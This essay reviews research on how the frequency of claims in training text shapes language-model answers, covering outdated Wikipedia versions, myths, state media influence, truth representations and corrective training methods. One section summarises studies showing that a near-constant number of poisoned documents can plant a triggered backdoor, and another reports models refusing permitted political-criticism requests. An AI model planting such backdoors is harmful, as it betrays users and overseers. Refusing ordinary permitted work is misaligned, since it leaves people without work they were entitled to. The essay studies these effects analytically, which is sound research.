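In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that training text is weighted towards old versions of Wikipedia articles. They collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they predicted the text from mid-2019 best.

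To find out why, the team searched the RedPajama corpus for near copies of the articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. Over 80% matched versions from before 2023. Other websites republish Wikipedia articles, and a new Common Crawl snapshot contains many pages that are years old. Filters for duplicates often miss copies with small differences, such as different citation numbers.

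The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its creators repeated three times, and models trained on the Pile predict Wikipedia text from that month best. A version of Pythia trained on the same corpus without the duplicates best predicted text from an earlier date, apparently because removing the extra copies of the newer text let older versions dominate. This is fairly good evidence that repetition determines which version a model predicts best, although removing duplicates also changed the rest of the corpus.

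But a model could predict the 2019 version of an article better than a later version and still answer correctly when asked who won an election in 2022, because the two versions usually have most of their sentences in common. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested preferences between individual facts in four models. It selected cases in which a model could produce the newer fact when the prompt included a cue about time. Models preferred the older fact in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases, with the lowest rate in the smallest model.

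When a model gives an outdated answer, a user may get the current one by including a date in the question, since the time cue made the newer fact more likely in all four models. But without counts from the models' training text, this result can't show that the models gave the older fact because more documents stated it.

### Myths that people believe more than models do

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) found that four language models accepted common myths less often than people do, which suggests that models don't simply repeat popular beliefs. Koopman and Zuccon asked each model whether 50 myths were true or false, including that we use only 10% of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People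 accepted 51% and 63% in two sets of results from an earlier study.

This is evidence against the idea that a model believes whatever the public believes, but it may be compatible with frequency matching. People who think we use only 10% of our brains rarely write about it, while psychologists and journalists write articles to correct them. The myth could be common among people and still have a low support share. This is plausible because most false medical claims in Dolma had minority support. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have read more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they couldn't check without the training data. Post-training could also explain part of the gap.

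Another weakness of the comparison is that the correct answer to all 50 questions was "false", so a model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score. A few of the myths are also debatable. For example, a model that agrees that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm isn't clearly mistaken.

Koopman and Zuccon also had the models write a passage supporting each myth, then put such passages in the prompt and asked the question again. Llama 3.3 now accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. When the added passages instead explained why each statement was a myth, GPT-4o accepted 8% and the other three accepted none. The models had evidently learned arguments for both sides, and the prompt affected which side they gave.

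### Why agreement between models proves little

A cautious user might ask several models the same question and trust an answer they all give. This works well if the models make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three models gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The table shows how often a unanimous answer would be right under three assumptions about their errors.

| Errors | All three right | All three wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
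|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Same falsehood on 10% of questions, other errors independent | 63.2% | 10.1% | 86% |
| Always on the same questions | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80% |

If the models always fail on the same questions, asking all three is no better than asking one. Even in the middle row, about one unanimous answer in seven is false.

Models from different developers may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Jia and colleagues found that the counts of medical abbreviations in Dolma and RedPajama are correlated, largely because the two corpora draw on similar websites. Cheng and colleagues found that LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo models all lean towards Wikipedia text from around April 2019. All three were trained on C4, which comes from that month's Common Crawl snapshot, and on other Common Crawl snapshots.

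The models also make some of the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues chose many of their questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and argued that its imitative falsehoods would probably carry over to GPT-J because the two had similar training text. OLMo, Flan T5 and Alpaca come from different organisations, yet none of them denied the claims about fluoride and magnets. Both claims had majority support in all three corpora, so the models' agreement may only reflect that shared majority, and it adds no new evidence about fluoride. The same would be true if several developers had collected text from many websites where state-coordinated media had placed a claim.

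Comparing models' answers is still useful for catching errors that have no common source. Two models that invent a birthday for an obscure person will seldom choose the same date, so a disagreement can show that at least one is guessing. To catch a shared falsehood, a user needs a source that doesn't depend on how often web pages repeat a claim. Ravichander and colleagues used the official index of Python packages, which shows whether a package exists regardless of how many pages mention it.

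## Can an institution change what models say by publishing more?

A government that runs newspapers, websites and apps can put the same account of events into thousands of documents and stop other people from publishing a different one. If models follow the support share, either action should change their answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of this effect, most of them about China, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They conclude that state control of the media already influences commercial models through their training text, although only one of the studies changed what a model was trained on.

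| Study | What the researchers did | Evidence about the effect of training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for Chinese state media | Descriptive |
| 2 | Tested whether commercial models could complete state media phrases | Descriptive |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state media | Causal, for that model |
| 4 and 5 | Compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English | Correlational |
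| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with each country's press freedom | Correlational |

### State media in an open corpus

The companies that make ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training text, so the team searched CulturaX, an open web corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared these with two collections of state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party (Blueprint for Free Speech, *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*).

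Websites often shorten or edit the articles they republish, so the team looked for partial overlap. They split each document into overlapping runs of five words and calculated the cosine similarity between documents. If no run repeats within a document, this is

similarity = runs in common / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

A web page counted as a match if its similarity to any state article was at least 0.2. To match, two documents with 500 runs each would have to share at least 100 of them, and a 500-run article and a 2,000-run web page would have to share at least 200.

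According to the team's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The proportion was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and reached 24% among those with keywords about the Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee).

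The comparison with Wikipedia probably overstates the imbalance in real training, because developers often add Wikipedia separately and may repeat it. The 24% also doesn't measure how much of the text supports the official view. The other 76% may express the same views in different words or take no position, and a critic who quotes an official speech at length could count as a match. But the method detects text that has spread beyond official outlets. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

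### Phrases that commercial models can complete

To test whether commercial models had been trained on similar text, the team gave them the first halves of 1,000 phrases distinctive of state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web pages. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending was close enough to the real one. For a 20-character ending, that meant fewer than eight character changes would make the two identical. Waight and colleagues report that the five GPT and Claude models in the original test completed 3–10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web text.

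The models' training data therefore probably included state media or pages that reused its wording. The test isn't conclusive, because official language is formulaic and a model might predict an ending from similar phrases. A model can also complete a slogan without endorsing it in answers to questions.

Messing, another member of the team, reran the test on newer models and found much higher rates. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring program searched the whole reply for the best match, so longer replies had more chances to match. The newer models also received an instruction to continue the text without commenting on it.

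### Further training on state media

The causal study used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose it because its training text contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026). They trained separate copies on scripted state news, other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 model without this added training.

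After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese-language questions in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000 articles, it described China as a democratic country, whereas the original model had described it as an autocracy.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. Some of the shift to 80% therefore comes from further training on Chinese text of any kind, and the difference between the three copies is a better measure of what state media adds. The 80% also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so slight changes in tone could produce the same figure as complete reversals.

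The training also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, whose writing systems share characters with the training text. The effect was weaker when the researchers asked in English.

This is good evidence that training on state media can make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, warns that recently added documents influence a model more. State text was also far more concentrated than in ordinary training. It made up every document in the extra training on scripted news, compared with about one in 61 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

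### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The team tested this with 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether a named person is a good leader. The team translated the answers so that a judge could compare each pair in the same language.

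In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, nine people rated GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons on questions about China. On questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

When language models did the judging, the Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. On 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese, the Chinese answer won nearly 75% of the time for Claude Sonnet and about 68% for GPT-4o. In these tests GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so each judged some of its own answers. The human ratings don't have this problem, but they cover only GPT-3.5.

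The researchers later tested nine newer models, with a panel of six models as judges. *Model Audit* reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

### Press freedom and favourable answers

The last study looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so one government can influence much of the media in that language. The researchers asked each model political questions about the country in that language and in English, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

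Models gave more favourable answers in the local language in countries where the press was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time in countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time in those with the most. In Messing's rerun with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries.

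That is a very strong relationship, but averaging many answers for each country removes most of the scatter between individual questions. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from freer countries in wealth, laws on insulting rulers and how much text people publish online, any of which could affect a model's answers. The study also can't separate the effect of publishing official views from the effect of silencing critics.

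The researchers acknowledge that no single study proves their case, and argue from all six together. State media appears in open training text, and commercial models can complete its phrases. Training one model on more of it made the model's answers more favourable, especially in Chinese. Commercial models differ between languages in the same way, and similar differences appear in other countries with restricted media. This makes it likely that state media contributes to the differences between languages, but how much is unknown because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the text. The researchers also found no evidence that governments had published the material to influence models.

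### Developers' own restrictions

A developer can also restrict what its model says, regardless of the training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to limit politically sensitive content. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, because its English answers were strongly favourable too. *Cross-Model Audit* compared models within each language and put the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro giving the more favourable answer about China at about 40 times those of the average model. Comparing a model's answers in two languages can therefore miss a bias that appears in both.

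Refusals also affect the results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is different from repeating a falsehood.

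Western models refuse some political requests as well. Osmonbekov describes how the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, tested ten models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi, but Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Google presumably trained both models on similar text, so the difference between them probably comes more from post-training than from how often the corpus praises Xi.

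In the original comparisons between languages, the judges treated a refusal as an answer, and it usually lost to a substantive one. The rerun left out any question a model refused in either language. The gap remained, so refusals alone can't explain it, although restrictions might also soften the answers a model does give.

Comparing two scripts for the same language avoids some of the differences between Chinese and English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared answers in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with answers in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It found censorship bias in the answers, which we would expect if a model learns from the different media published in each script. But a developer's post-training could also treat the two scripts differently.

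### Does the share matter, or the number?

Doubling the number of documents that endorse a claim raises its support share as much as halving the number that oppose it. A government can therefore gain as much by suppressing criticism as by publishing more.

The effect of publishing more depends on how much others have written about the question. The table shows the effect that 800 additional endorsing documents would have for an obscure topic and for a widely discussed one.

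| Documents before | Support share before | Support share after |
|---|---|---|
| 400 endorse, 600 oppose | 40% | 67% |
| 400,000 endorse, 600,000 oppose | 40% | 40.05% |

In a corpus of a billion documents, these 800 would make up less than one in a million, yet they would reverse the majority on the obscure topic. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that a very small fraction of false medical text in a training corpus made harmful answers more common. This may be partly because a small fraction of the whole corpus can still be a large share of its text about a particular treatment.

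In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. A nearly constant number of malicious documents was enough to change a model's behaviour, even though the largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest. This seems at first to show that the documents' share of the training text doesn't matter at all.

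However, the experiments studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, the malicious documents supply every example of what follows it, however large the corpus is. A claim about a president's record, by contrast, appears alongside other accounts, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of documents could change what a model says about a well-known subject.

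The size of the training corpus can affect whether a model learns rare material at all. The same number of documents will be further apart in a larger corpus, which should give a model more time to forget each one. But the models trained on more text were also larger, and Chang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from each exposure.

### Recent false stories and live search

When journalists tested popular chatbots on state propaganda, the chatbots did better than these studies might suggest. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test, run with NewsGuard, of six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For each story, the researchers asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked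 the stories about three quarters of the time, even though answers that mixed accurate and misleading statements counted as failures.

Every chatbot could search the web. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the models' training data probably contained little or nothing about many of them. The answers depended largely on which pages the chatbots found and how they evaluated those pages. In one answer, ChatGPT noted that the figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media.

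The claims were also short and easy to check. A single reliable report can establish who shelled a monastery. Waight and colleagues mostly measured judgements that no single page can settle, such as whether a leader is good or how favourably to describe a political system, so a model could do well on NPR's questions and still be biased on theirs.

Repetition still influences chatbots that use search, because they can search only what people have published. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded.

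NPR's questions were all in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

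That gap amounts to about 20 of the 220 answers in each language, and three of the chatbots did worse in English. The gap was proportionally larger for common propaganda phrases, which appeared in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. The audit can't show whether these phrases came from the chatbots' training text or from the pages they found.

Publishing more can also help correct a falsehood. Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training text may greatly improve its answers about the stories those articles cover. Fact-checking articles usually state what really happened. In an experiment by Mayne and colleagues, including that information reduced acceptance of false claims much more than warnings alone did.

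## Can a model hold back a claim it has often read?

A model can hold back a familiar falsehood only if it represents truth separately from familiarity and its representation of truth affects its answer. Researchers have found signs that models represent the two separately, but models often output the familiar claim anyway.

### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models judge claims by their truth or by how plausible they sound. Each prompt began with claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge either one of 287 truths that sound false, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or one of 277 common misconceptions that sound true, such as that frogs are reptiles.

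The team gave this test to checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, even after trillions of tokens, contrary to the usual assumption that models improve steadily during pretraining. Such switches can be abrupt. In a related arithmetic test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could either continue the pattern or do the next sum. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests remained stable.

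One more training step hardly changed the models' behaviour, so the switches are not just noise from the latest batch of text. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple and general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent text influences which one the model uses. In the arithmetic test, they could keep a model using either method by choosing which pretraining text to train it on next.

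The results for truth need careful interpretation because the right answer seems to be "true" for every surprising truth and "false" for every misconception. A model that drifted towards answering "true" would improve on the surprising truths and get worse on the misconceptions without learning anything. The team also chose the claims by how they sound and didn't count how often they appear in the training text. Lists of trivia repeat many surprising truths, so some of these claims may be very familiar to a model.

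### Why a model might track truth

Pretraining does not reward a model for marking statements as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models learn to do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a page claims that the Moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the rest of the page better by giving more probability to other falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat.

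The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain or uncertain, and as having happened or not. About 2.1% of the events labelled certain were negative, meaning they were labelled as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both negative 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence that false claims cluster together, because the labels describe what an article reports, and an accurate article that mentions two events that didn't happen would count.

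The team then built a toy model to test whether such clustering is enough. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that works out from the first answer which kind of example it is reading can predict the second answer better. When there are many possible answers, this lowers its average loss on the second answer by

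saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are correct and only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even at 99%, the model eventually learned the distinction. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of examples, but a simple classifier could separate true from false examples using the model's internal activity only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised second answer whenever the first answer was wrong.

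In a simplified version of the mechanism, the model adds together its representations of the subject and the stated answer. If they match, parts of them cancel and the total is smaller. A later step rescales every total to the same size, which amplifies the remaining signal and makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, the total is larger and the prediction is less certain.

In this toy text, however, the true answer to each question is by definition the frequent one. If 99% of the examples had given Toronto as Canada's capital, the model would presumably have treated "Toronto" as a sign of a reliable passage and "Ottawa" as a sign of an unreliable one. The experiment explains how a model can learn to detect disagreement with most of its training text, but not how it would recognise that the majority is wrong.

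Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which languages people speak. The model gave the correct word in the next sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a "true minus false" direction to its internal activity raised that probability again. The model had therefore stored the right answer and lowered its probability because of the surrounding text, as the hypothesis predicts. But it may just have copied a pattern of wrong answers from the prompt.

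### Familiar conclusions

A prompt can also call for a model to set a familiar claim aside. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The team then replaced the premises with random ones, so that "yes" was almost always wrong. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer yes when they rated the conclusion true on its own.

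The models also relied on how common words are. They were 1.5 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion if its verb was much more common in books than the verb in the premise. Relying on frequency often gives the right answer, because general words like "run" are more common than specific ones like "sprint", and anyone who sprints also runs.

McKenna and colleagues conclude that models accept statements that appear in their training text. But they couldn't search that text, so they identified the statements by asking each model whether the conclusion was true. Their result shows that the models' answers depended on which conclusions the models already labeled true instead of on the premise, but not that the effect grows with the number of documents. The problem appeared in GPT-3.5, which had been post-trained, as well as in the base models LLaMA and PaLM, so post-training had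 not removed it.

More recent models still make errors of this kind, though some make few. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact to each description that ruled one of them out. They tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations without web search. Given only the two names to choose from, the models picked the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, depending on the configuration. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

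The team also wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash a hundred metres away. Walking is tempting because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which a prompt brings to mind a cue and a task associated with it. The weight of each pair depends on counts in the training text:

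weight = (cue's share of all cues) × (task's share of that cue's appearances)

They prove that the more frequent pair then dominates the answer. But the proof assumes that once a prompt has suggested two candidates, its remaining details don't change their relative weight, which is close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption also can't be generally true of real models, because the best configuration used the decisive fact correctly in 97.5% of cases. For the everyday questions, the misleading associations came from a survey in which people said which words they associate with others, so errors on those questions are only indirect evidence about training text.

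### False premises in routine tasks

A user may also supply the false claim. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 false claims for *Knowing but Not Correcting* and gave each to eight models in two ways, alone and as part of a routine task with some background and instructions about the output. Another language model judged whether each response corrected the claim or went along with it. The last column shows how often a model failed to correct a claim within a task, among the claims it corrected when they stood alone.

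| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected within a task | Known errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

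Models probably let errors pass less often in ordinary use than these rates suggest. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so models that stayed silent were partly following instructions. The team also wrote up to ten versions of each task and reported how many attempts it took to make a model comply, usually one to four. This suggests that a single failure among the ten was enough to count, in which case the rate for any one request would be lower.

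Chen and colleagues examined how Qwen3.5-9B processed 134 false claims that it corrected when they stood alone but not when they appeared within a task. The model rated the false words about equally unlikely in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96. Attention to the claim in the model's early layers was only about 60% as strong within a task as when the claim stood alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. That is plausible, because the model did correct these claims when they stood alone, but a low probability for a word doesn't show that the model has identified the statement as false.

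When the team added a "correction" direction to the activity in the model's middle layers, the model's correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. The model evidently had the knowledge already, and changing how it responds was enough to bring out much of it. The benchmark doesn't compare common misconceptions with obscure errors, so it can't show whether models are less likely to correct claims they have read often.

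### Reasoning and ordinary post-training

Reasoning before answering should help if a model has stored the right answer but produces a more familiar one first. On ElephantBench, reasoning helped some large models recall both documented answers much more often, but it did little for smaller ones.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 10.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 16.3% to 15.5% for Qwen3-8B, and rose from 23.7% to 24.3% for Llama 3 8B. This was a poor test of reasoning because these were base models that hadn't been trained to reason, and the two sample questions in the prompt had short answers without reasoning, which probably encouraged the models to answer the same way.

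The same study makes a rare comparison of a model before and after ordinary post-training. The base version of Qwen3-4B answered 13.1% of the PopQA questions correctly, and the version trained to follow instructions answered 10.7% correctly. The right answer was among the base version's 50 most likely answers for 31.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for the instruction version. When the right answer was among those 50, however, the instruction version gave it a higher probability on average (32% compared with 12%).

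Post-training seems to have concentrated this model's probability on fewer answers without making it more likely to choose correctly. Like lowering the temperature, that would tend to make the most likely answer even more likely. But this is only one small model, and the prompt may have suited the base version better. Post-training aimed at truthfulness may do more, as Joshi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca suggested.

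### Training against frequent wrong answers

Liu and colleagues argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times more often than "Brand B shoes are blue", a model can keep its loss low by learning that "shoes are" usually precedes "red" and ignoring the brand. When the researchers asked a Qwen model what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 most likely answers.

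Their method, PretrainRL, makes frequent wrong answers less likely while teaching the right ones. For each type of question, they had the model generate many answers and listed the 20 it produced most often. They then paired the right answer to each question with five wrong ones from the list and trained the base model to lower

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(right) / p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong))]) + λ · next-word loss

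Here p is the model's current probability for an answer and p₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β and λ are settings. The part in brackets grows when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. A model can increase it by making the wrong answer very unlikely without making the right one any likelier, so the team added the ordinary next-word loss on the right answer. The table shows accuracy on PopQA after training with each part of the loss alone and with both.

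| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Right answers against wrong ones only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-word training on right answers only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Most of the gain for the Qwen models came from training on the right answers, and suppressing the frequent wrong ones added another 8 to 10 percentage points. The Llama comparison is hard to interpret because training on the right answers alone made that model worse. All the models used the same training settings, which may not have suited Llama.

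The team appears to have trained and tested the models on the same PopQA questions, so the results show that PretrainRL helps a model memorise particular rare facts, not that it makes the model less likely to give popular answers in general. The method may have the same limit as Kang and Choi's rebalanced training, which hardly helped with new facts.

The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school maths problems. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, and it improved slightly on harder maths. Liu and colleagues describe this as no noticeable decline, which understates the drop of almost six points on BBH.

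The wrong answers came from the model's own output, not from counts in a corpus. When the team instead drew them at random from the most popular tenth of answers, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8%. The errors a model makes most often are evidently not the same as the most popular answers overall, so popularity alone is a rough guide to which answers need suppressing.

### Rewards based on corpus counts

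Developers can also use frequency as a training signal. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, first checked 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted a subject and an object from each sentence and counted how often the words of both appeared near each other in Wikipedia. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

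Their method, CorVer, turns these counts into rewards. During training, a model writes 16 responses to each question, each with brief reasoning and a final answer. A sentence scores −0.2 if its count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, 0 if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more. A correct final answer usually adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 1, so a response that makes a true but rare claim can still score well. Training makes the better-scoring text more likely. The model doesn't search the corpus when it later answers users.

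CorVer improved accuracy for all six models on all five tests, by an average of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points per model. Some of this improvement would have happened without the count rewards. The smallest Llama model's average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7% with CorVer, and to about 32.6% when the team rewarded only correct answers and proper format. The count rewards therefore account for roughly five of the seven points, although each figure comes from a single training run. Fan and colleagues trained on questions from datasets other than PopQA, so their gains on PopQA are better evidence of a general improvement than PretrainRL's.

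On PopQA, CorVer raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points for the least popular quarter. This widened the gap between them, so CorVer's gains do not mean that the models became less dependent on frequency.

Its rewards are also often wrong about individual sentences. Going by the hand check, about a quarter of the sentences that receive the largest penalty are true, and about a fifth of those that receive a bonus are false. A popular misconception can receive the bonus because its subject and object often appear together. Models still improved on TruthfulQA by an average of 9.6 points. The scoring checked whether an answer shared more words with the listed true answers than with the false ones, so part of the improvement may be in wording rather than truthfulness.

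Co-occurrence doesn't show how two things are related, so Fan and colleagues tested a stricter count. They also searched for the words that describe the relation, and cut the reward if these never appeared with the subject and object. With this change, the smallest Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. Authors can describe the same relation in many ways, so a search for particular words probably penalises many true sentences.

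Counting how often terms appear together in text can still catch errors that another model would miss. One model gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. GPT-4o-mini accepted the claim, but Wikipedia never mentions 11777 with the town. A model used as a judge may have the same gaps as the model it judges.

### Using counts to decide when to search

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it look up whatever it is likely to get wrong. Kandpal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both found that documents help most with rare facts, so it makes sense to search when counts are low. QuCo-RAG, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses co-occurrence counts to decide when to search. Fan and colleagues reused QuCo-RAG's program for extracting subjects and objects.

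A count has one clear advantage over asking a model how confident it is, because a model may be very confident in a popular wrong answer. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences with a count of zero and 100 with a count of 20 or more, with the same accuracy as the corresponding groups in Fan and colleagues' check. Searching for evidence only on the zero-count sentences would cover 76 of the 95 errors. More searching of the same kind wouldn't find the other 19, because their subjects and objects already appear together often. The system would therefore never look up a falsehood that thousands of pages repeat.
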